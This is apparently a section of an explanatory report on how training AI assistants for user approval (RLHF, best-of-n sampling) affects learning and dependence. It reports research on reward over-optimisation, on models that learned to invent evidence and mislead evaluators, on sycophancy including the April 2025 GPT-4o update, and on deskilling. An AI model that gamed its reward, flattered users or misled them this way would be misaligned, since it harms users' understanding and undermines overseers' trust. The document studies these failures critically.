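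To show a loss, researchers have to test people before they start using the assistant and again later, and find that their scores fell more than those of similar people without it. A single test at the end can't distinguish a loss from a smaller gain. In the example at the start of this section, the AI group scored 68 and the control group 75, which would mean the AI group learned less if both groups began at 60, but got worse if both began at 75.

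By this standard, the trials mostly show people missing out on learning rather than losing knowledge they already had. The programmers were new to Trio, so they had no knowledge of it to lose. Nearly everyone in the logic-puzzle study improved, though the people with cheap help seem to have improved less. The students in Turkey were practising topics from that semester's course. The ALEKS data compare different students in 2021 and 2025, so a fall in the average doesn't mean that any individual forgot anything.

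The second fractions experiment comes closest to showing a decline. People who used GPT-5 mainly for answers scored 11 points lower on the final test than on the pretest, while the control group's score hardly changed. But these people had chosen how to use the assistant, and the two tests used different problems. They probably missed some practice or stopped trying as hard, since people are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour.

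*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that researchers' methods leave a gap. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them applying skills they already have. Controlled trials can show new skills forming, but only in small groups. The paper accepts that the evidence so far doesn't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

A plain chatbot that gives people answers can clearly leave them knowing less than if they had practised without it, at least when they are tested soon afterwards. Finding out whether years of use would weaken existing skills requires separate evidence from people, such as doctors, who were good at their jobs before AI was introduced.

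## What happens when a system is trained to win approval

People often misjudge which help benefits them, as the studies of plans, mnemonics and physics classes found. Training a system on their ratings increases the risk because it makes whatever people rate highly more common, including things they like that get in the way of learning. The misjudgments alone might do little damage. If ratings were just noise, highly rated responses would teach about as well as any others.

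### A toy model

Suppose an assistant can write many different responses to the same request, and that they differ in two ways. Quality, Q, is how accurate and clear a response is. Answer-giving, G, is how much of the work it does for the person, so the worked solution to the fraction problem has a high G and the hint has a low one. Q and G are independent standard normal variables. In other words, each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Raters like both, but only quality helps people learn:

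rating: R = Q + G

learning: L = Q − c × G

The number c is the harm that a unit of answer-giving does to learning, relative to the good that a unit of quality does.

A simple way to optimise for ratings is best-of-n sampling: the assistant generates n responses and returns the one the reward model scores highest. If the reward model predicts ratings perfectly, any failure comes from the ratings themselves.

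A high rating could come from quality, answer-giving or both. Because the two vary equally and count equally, each contributes half of the rating on average. The expected learning for a given rating is therefore

E[L | R] = R/2 − c × R/2 = (1 − c) × R/2.

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. Ratings have a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41), so the best of 16 ratings averages about 2.50. Half of that, about 1.25, comes from quality and half from answer-giving. If c = 0, expected learning is +1.25. If c = 1.5, it is about −0.62, and people would have learned more from a response picked at random.

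| | One response | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rating | 0 | 1.46 | 2.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected learning, c = 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| Expected learning, c = 0.5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Expected learning, c = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected learning, c = 1.5 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.62 | −0.83 |

The sign flips at c = 1 because selecting for ratings raises quality and answer-giving by the same amount. When c is below 1, the benefit of the extra quality outweighs the harm of the extra answer-giving. At 1 they cancel out, and above 1 the harm is larger. The ratings are equally good in every case, so a developer who saw only the top row couldn't tell which of the other rows applied.

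The threshold is 1 only because Q and G vary equally. In general, it is the variance of Q divided by the variance of G. If nearly all of an assistant's responses are accurate and clear, they may differ much more in how much work they do for the person than in quality. If the variance of G were four times that of Q, the sign would flip at c = 0.25. Selecting for ratings could therefore become more harmful to learning as assistants improve, because less variation in quality is left to select.

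The trials of AI help suggest that c is above 0 when people can copy a full answer, but don't show how large it is. c might even be negative for beginners who can't use a hint.

The same logic applies to RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that when training pressure is weak, any feature of the responses changes by roughly

training pressure × covariance of that feature with the reward.

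The covariance is positive if, before training, responses with more of the feature tended to earn higher rewards, and negative if they tended to earn lower ones. In the toy model, the covariance of learning with the rating is 1 − c, so it also changes sign at c = 1. Under strong pressure, a few responses with extremely high rewards can outweigh all the others and reverse the direction of the change.

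### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimisation can make the relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse:

- Regressional: selecting by an imperfect measure also selects for noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will end up with some tall people who play badly.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes into an unusual range where the old relationship no longer holds. Longer answers might be better up to a page and worse after that.
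- Causal: the optimiser's own action breaks the link. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the measure. A company might tune a model to win votes on a public leaderboard instead of making it more useful.

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and both length examples follow *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

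At c = 0, the toy model shows only the regressional kind. Answer-giving then only adds noise to the rating as a measure of learning, so a rating of 2.50 comes with only 1.25 of learning, but learning still rises with the rating. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind to beat, because someone who knows how noisy a measure is can adjust for the noise.

At c = 1.5, the ratings are a bad proxy for learning from the start. Learning falls by 0.25 points for each extra point of rating, whether the assistant draws four responses or 64. The relationship stays the same, and best-of-n only makes the existing problem bigger. The toy model can't show an extremal failure because its lines are straight. It can't show a causal failure either, because drawing more responses doesn't change how the features relate. It also contains nobody who could exploit the ratings.

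The bell curves also make the toy model optimistic. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If they have much fatter tails than the goal does, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. In the toy model, the equivalent would be that a few responses get enormous ratings for reasons unrelated to quality. An assistant that drew more responses would then be more likely to deliver one of these.

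### Scores that rise and then fall

Testing this on real ratings would be expensive, because researchers would need people to rate new responses at every stage of training. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label the preferred response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models to score highly on the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

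They measured how far optimisation had moved a model by the KL divergence from where it started, the quantity that Ouyang and colleagues penalised in training. For best-of-n it has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This follows from ranking every response by reward, with rank u running from 0 (the lowest reward) to 1 (the highest). A single random draw is equally likely to have any rank, but the best of n has rank u with density n × u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density, over the responses that best-of-n picks, is log n − (n − 1)/n. Best-of-16 therefore moves a model by about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), best-of-1,000 by about 5.9, and best-of-60,000 by about 10.

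Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed simple curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they were:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. (This β is different from the weight on the KL penalty.) With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n would peak at d = 2, or roughly best-of-150, and be back where it started at d = 4, while the proxy score would keep climbing. The researchers found the same shape across proxy models of different sizes. They fitted the best-of-n curve to results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

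Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty helped less than one might expect and worked much like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result could depend on their settings. The larger of the two language models they tested didn't over-optimise more than the smaller one.

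Gao and colleagues attribute the bend mainly to extremal failure, which occurs when training pushes responses beyond what the reward model has seen. Collecting new ratings during training should therefore help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β × d × log k to the final gold score under reinforcement learning. But new ratings wouldn't remove regressional failure. They also wouldn't reduce answer-giving, since people would presumably like it just as much in every round.

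These were GPT-3 models, but later researchers have found the same pattern with newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model against a reward model that led a popular ranking. The model improved a lot on AlpacaEval, where a language model chooses between responses, but got worse on two tests of instruction following.

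In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised model gets better at what the reward model measures, even on new examples, but that isn't what the developer wanted. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the assistant and the other to check it. This can expose an assistant that exploits the quirks of one reward model, but not raters' preference for being given answers, because that preference would appear in both halves of the data.

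Most of these experiments measure the gap between a reward model and the preferences it is meant to represent. Gao and colleagues say their set-up leaves out the gap between people's labels and what they really want. So a developer could stop training at the peak of the gold curve and still have an assistant that teaches less than it did before.

### Evaluators who approved more and judged worse

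In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested with real people whether responses become more convincing without becoming more correct. They trained two small language models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide whether each answer to a question was correct. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. The researchers compared these decisions with the right answers for 250 questions in each task, using the model's output from before and after RLHF. For the question task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements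 of similar arguments and one trained on general preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests.

| Set-up | Change in approval | Wrong decisions | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
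| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the set-ups. The last column is the most worrying because it covers only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original.

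Wen and colleagues read the outputs and found that the trained model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In one case, it supported a false claim about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

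*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* seemed to show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but the training had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the ICLR Blogposts site. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to a check using GPT-4o. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could score an argument only by how plausible it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same answer letter for about 98% of the questions.

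They then gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When they removed the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy fell back to near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the passage.

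The critics didn't repeat the tests with people, and they retrained a model in only one of the three set-ups. The original code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in the programming tests. They dispute that this study shows much about how often models mislead people in ordinary RLHF, but not that training on feedback gives models an incentive to do so.

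*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a response from Wen's team. They said that many companies still have to cut long texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real people don't have time to check a long source. But their paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard practice.

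Both sets of results fit the explanation that training makes responses more correct when the assistant and the reward model can both find out what is true, and more persuasive when neither can. The original study is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, but it may fairly represent what happens when raters can't check the answers, much as a beginner who rates an explanation of fractions can't check it.

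### Length, formatting, confidence and agreement

Answer-giving is only one feature that could raise ratings without helping people learn. Researchers have better evidence about four others.

Lambert calls length the surface feature that training rewards most. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, tend to prefer longer answers because they seem more thorough and trustworthy. Some automatic chatbot tests began correcting for length after models earned unrealistic scores by writing more. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, reports that the model's responses kept getting longer without becoming correspondingly more useful, so the developers subtracted a length penalty from the reward.

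Training for approval doesn't explain all of the increase in length, because the responses in *Rufus-Air* had already grown while the model was learning from examples and from rewards for successful outcomes, before the developers used a reward model for preferences. Penalising length doesn't solve over-optimisation either. In the 2024 experiments on training directly from comparisons, a length correction changed how far the model could move from its starting point for a given result, but it didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

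Formatting is harder to dismiss as a trick. Lambert compares answers from the same models before and after preference training. The earlier answers were often a single block of prose. The later ones contained the same facts but started with a definition and used headings and numbered lists. He finds these easier to read and use, and argues more broadly that style has real value. Clear headings probably help someone who is looking something up. For someone revising for an exam, they might make the structure of a subject easier to grasp, or only create the feeling of clarity that Nguyen warned about.

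Style can also win votes. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that an "experimental chat version" ranked second on Chatbot Arena. According to Lambert, Meta had tuned this version for the site's voters, and it wrote long, relentlessly enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released to the public later ranked far lower, and the site changed its policies. If Lambert is right, this was an adversarial Goodhart failure, because Meta wanted a high rank while the site's operators wanted to find out which models people prefer to use.

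Confident language can hide weak content. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering, which means misleading people with technically true statements. These faults differ from plain error, and a reader might miss them even after checking every fact.

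Agreement has the best evidence of the four. Telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a sign that the user believed something false, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the responses that agreed scored higher on average.

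The researchers then used best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Larger values of n made sycophantic answers more common on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and rarer on the rest. Training on these rewards would therefore improve honesty on most of the questions but worsen it on a substantial minority.

A reward model can also score corrections higher on average when raters usually prefer agreement, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose raters pick the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but pick the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing response scores about 0.4 points higher in each of the nine comparisons and about 4.6 points lower in the tenth, so corrections score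 slightly higher on average.

If a user says that 7/8 − 1/2 is 6/6 and the assistant agrees, the agreement itself prevents learning. Length, formatting and confidence may be harmless or useful, depending on the person and the content. These studies show how approval can diverge from accuracy or usefulness, but they don't show how it affects learning, because none of them measured what people learned from the responses.

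### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

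OpenAI followed with *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025, admitting that the updated model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Lambert quotes a conversation in which someone said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says such ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse by favouring agreeable responses. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations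 also contributed.

This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no figures for how much each change mattered, so it does not establish that thumbs-up ratings alone caused the episode. But OpenAI trained the model and identified the ratings as a likely contributor, which makes this better evidence about commercial practice than experiments on small models.

Thumbs-up ratings may be especially prone to this problem because they come from the person who asked the question. Most of InstructGPT's contractors were judging answers to other people's questions, so they had less reason to want agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, because those people share any mistake the prompt contains. This conflicts with the earlier argument for trusting ratings, which gave the most weight to the person who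 made the request. That person may know best what they wanted but still be the worst judge of whether the answer should have contradicted them.

OpenAI's checks before the launch failed too. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone. OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy, and it chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, which it now calls the wrong decision.

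The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. If training makes a model better at winning approval, a test of approval will show an improvement. The testers who noticed something wrong had no measurements to support their concern against the good results.

### What developers have changed

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback, to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the figures look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes address the main failures it described. But long-term satisfaction doesn't measure understanding, since a student could stay happy for a whole term with an assistant that does their homework.

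Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct fix, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

Agreement is 1 if the response endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise, and λ is just large enough to stop training from making the assistant more sycophantic than it was before. They prove that this method changes the trained model as little as possible while meeting that condition, but they didn't test the method. Developers would also need a reliable way to detect agreement. People often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and training against a flawed detector would create another proxy to exploit.

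OpenAI couldn't report whether its changes had worked, since it published its account only a week after the update. Shapira and colleagues cite 2025 research that still found sycophancy in leading models, and they found that public reward models often favoured agreement in 2026. They didn't test the private reward models that companies such as OpenAI use, so it remains unclear how much commercial assistants have improved since the GPT-4o update. To find out, evaluators would need to give old and new versions the same questions containing the same false beliefs. Even then, an assistant could get a perfect score by correcting every mistake in a user's arithmetic, and still give the answer to someone who needed the practice.

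## Whether approval and usage figures reward dependence

Suppose a student asks an assistant for the answer to every fraction problem, likes the answers and comes back every day. The company's approval and usage figures would both look good whether or not the student could still start a problem alone. They might look even better if the student couldn't, because the student would have to keep coming back.

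### Reliance and dependence

Relying on an assistant is not a problem in itself. An accountant relies on a spreadsheet every working day, and few people would say that the spreadsheet has harmed them. Dependence is reliance that leaves a person less able or less willing to act without the tool. The amount of use doesn't separate the two, but other signs can:

- The person becomes distressed or gives up when the tool is missing. The people who skipped more problems after a short session with GPT-5 showed a mild form of this.
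- The person loses a skill they used to have.
- The person regrets the use when they think about it later.

Each sign can mislead on its own. Someone may panic during an outage because they have a deadline, or lose a skill they never wanted to keep. Someone can also be dependent without feeling any distress as long as the tool works.

Sharma and colleagues rated conversations with Claude on a four-level scale of reliance and dependency. At the lowest level, the assistant is one tool among many and the user functions normally without it. Mild cases involve habitual checking or some discomfort without the assistant. In moderate cases the user has difficulty functioning without it, and in severe cases they can't function without it at all. Of 3,850 conversations rated moderate or severe, nearly all involved intensive use for support. Many users dismissed therapy or family as inadequate, or worried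 about reaching message limits. In one severe group, users asked for decisions such as "should I shower or eat first". About a quarter of the users had no working human support.

This scale detects distress much better than lost skill, because a single conversation can't show what the person could do a year earlier.

### What Claude users approved of

The reliance scale was a side measure in Sharma and colleagues' study of how often a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's.

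Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were less common, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

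To see whether people liked these conversations, the researchers used a different set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-ups for these conversations with the average for all rated interactions. They looked separately at cases where the harm seemed to have happened, such as when a user reported sending a message the assistant had written and regretting it.

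| Risk | Example of a severe case | Approval where the risk was moderate or severe | Approval where the harm seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | Above average | Above average |
| Borrowed value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions against one's values | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Above average | Well below average |

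The low approval in the last column partly results from the method. The classifier often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who have just said they regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Still, ratings can evidently reflect harm that people notice before they rate. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them, so, like the person who copies down 5/4, they saw no reason to complain.

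Sharma and colleagues could not know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People also choose whether to rate, and those who do may not be typical. Risky conversations became more common in the rated data over the year, especially from about June 2025, even within the riskiest topics. The researchers can't say whether this happened because the models changed, the users changed, or a different kind of user began leaving ratings.

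The evidence on dependence is also indirect. The approval comparison covers the three risks in the table, not the reliance scale. Conversations with more signs of dependency carried these risks more often, but that doesn't establish that users approve of dependency itself.

The study offers even less evidence about learning, which it didn't measure. A student who copied answers like 5/16 from Claude every evening would get the lowest rating on all three risks, because the answers are correct and no personal values are at stake. The researchers also don't count every lost skill as harm, as their GPS example showed.

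### A reward model that didn't push either way

If users approve of risky conversations, training on approval might produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a reward model of the kind developers use in training.

The researchers first looked for prompts likely to produce disempowering answers, meaning answers that supported one of the three risks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message asked, for example, for confirmation of a claim or for a decision. A smaller model, instructed to behave badly, answered each one ten times, and the researchers kept the 360 prompts that most reliably produced disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 ordinary responses to each of these prompts, and another model judged which responses were disempowering.

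The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling with n up to 32, choosing responses in three ways. One used a standard reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The other two, included for comparison, used hypothetical reward models, one that always avoided disempowering responses and one that always picked them. As n rose, the share of disempowering responses chosen by the standard model changed little.

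This result counts against the claim that training on preferences necessarily creates dependence. Under Shapira and colleagues' covariance rule, a flat line suggests that disempowering responses received about the same rewards as others, at least on these prompts. Anthropic's reward model appears to have rewarded such responses less than the thumbs-ups alone would suggest, possibly because its training also covered honesty and harmlessness.

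But the reward model didn't discourage disempowering responses either, although better ones were often available. If just 20% of the responses to a prompt were acceptable, the chance that all 32 would be disempowering is 0.8^32, or less than one in 1,000. A reward model that favored acceptable responses could then nearly always have selected one.

The test also applied fairly little optimization pressure. By the formula that Gao and colleagues used, best-of-32 moves a model only about 2.5 nats from where it started, and reinforcement learning can move it further. The judging was also noisy, and the judge sometimes rated two responses with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase like "but you know best". The test covered only one company's reward model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which used users' thumbs-ups directly in training, seems to have turned out worse.

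### Flattering advice and the wish to return

Sharma and colleagues could only observe what users chose to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on whether people prefer an assistant that takes their side.

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where the community had decided the writer was in the wrong. They read an AI response that either defended the writer or agreed with the community. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told one version to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

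| Flattering version compared with the other | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the assistant's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |

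People gave higher ratings to the assistant that made them less willing to repair a relationship. They also described the flattering version as objective or fair about as often as the other version. Lee told reporters that a more neutral tone made no difference when the content stayed the same, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. If that is right, removing an assistant's compliments wouldn't solve the problem.

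In the experiment with real conflicts, neither version of the assistant was balanced, so some of the preference may reflect dislike of an assistant instructed to disapprove. Nobody knew who was at fault in those conflicts, and some participants may have had good reasons not to apologise. The experiment with imagined disputes avoids most of these problems because the critical response followed what the community had said. The gaps in quality ratings and stated reuse were the same size in both experiments.

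Cheng and colleagues published a larger version in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 people, and reached the same main conclusions. According to both titles, sycophantic AI promotes dependence, but people who say they would use an assistant again have shown only a preference. Cheng told HealthDay, in *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), that she worries people will lose the skills to handle arguments on their own, but the published work doesn't follow people to see whether this happens or whether they return to the assistant.

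### Doctors tested without their AI

The best evidence on skills people already had comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of the doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

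*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the plausible range of the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

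These doctors had the skill beforehand, so the study comes much closer to showing a loss than the trials with students did. But it was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI. The review notes that a change in the mix of patients, a seasonal effect or some other trend could explain the drop. It found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), researchers in Norway, have since reported a different result in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before the doctors had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

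| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations while doing others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Deskilling might therefore wear off once people go back to working without AI. That would reassure people who give up the tool, but not those who use it most days and occasionally have to manage without it.

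Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI, because it didn't help them. Their results are also compatible with a true fall to about 23%, and three of the six got worse while three got better. The less experienced doctors had been practising for about two years by the last phase, so their flat result could mean that AI kept them from learning as much as they otherwise would have.

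Other studies are broadly consistent with the Norwegian one. Pedersen and colleagues cite research by Okumura and others in which detection without AI didn't decline over three years, though the doctors may have improved with experience. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later examinations. The study was very small and retrospective.

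Together, the colonoscopy studies make a loss of skill plausible but don't establish it. Researchers in each study had to examine work done without AI to look for such a loss. A hospital could not have detected it by counting how often its doctors switched the AI on or by asking whether they liked it.

### Why return visits and time spent are weaker still

People give an opinion when they rate an assistant, but usage figures record only what they did, so the company has to guess why they did it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show mathematically how that guess can go wrong even for a company that only wants its users to be happy.

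Suppose a guest at a party eats nearly all the potato chips, and the host refills the bowl. The guest may have wanted more, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user of an online platform has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and only the reflective side's preferences count. The user views items one after another. Each item is worth v on average while the reflective side is interested, and viewing it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective side is still interested with probability q. With probability p, which they call "moreishness", the item hooks the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next item whether or not the reflective side is still interested.

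The user views 1/(1 − q) items on average before the reflective side has had enough. After that, the impulsive side adds p/(1 − p) items that bring no benefit and still cost W each. So, on average:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p × W/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective side stays away altogether. The table shows the calculation for v = 3 and W = 1.

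| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| As moreish as users will tolerate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish than that | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from the top row, a company could double the number of items viewed in two ways. One doubles the user's benefit and the other halves it, but both produce the same session length. If the company kept raising p, usage would climb until users suddenly quit, just after their benefit reached zero.

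Usage can also rise because content takes longer to do the same job. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Similarly, a student with ten fraction problems asks an assistant for help twice if the first two explanations teach the method, but ten times if they copy every answer. The student may give a thumbs-up in either case, but a company that maximised requests would prefer the assistant that didn't teach the method.

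Kleinberg and colleagues model feeds of posts and videos. They assume that having to choose what comes next interrupts a person's impulsive side. Someone using an assistant has to think of another request and type it, so they should be less likely than someone scrolling a feed to carry on without meaning to.

Return visits are more informative than time spent. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to visit, so longer sessions combined with fewer visitors suggest that people use the content more on impulse than because they value it. Companies could also ask people how much time they had wanted to spend and compare it with the time they did spend. In the third row of the table, the user wanted to view two items and viewed four. Minimizing regret is a poor goal by itself, though, because a platform could eliminate regret by losing all its visitors.

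But return visits are a good sign only if people can judge what a visit will do for them. The model rests on that assumption, and the studies of plans, mnemonics and physics classes suggest that it is often false when the benefit is learning.

Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out the process that defines dependence. They assume that users don't change, though they note that in real addiction past use changes how people feel with and without the product. In their terms, an assistant that weakened someone's skills would lower W, the value of doing without it. If W fell from 1 to 0.5 in the top row of the table, the net benefit of a visit would rise from 4 to 5. The person would have more reason to return because they had become worse at managing alone, even though the assistant had not improved.

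### What nobody has followed for long enough

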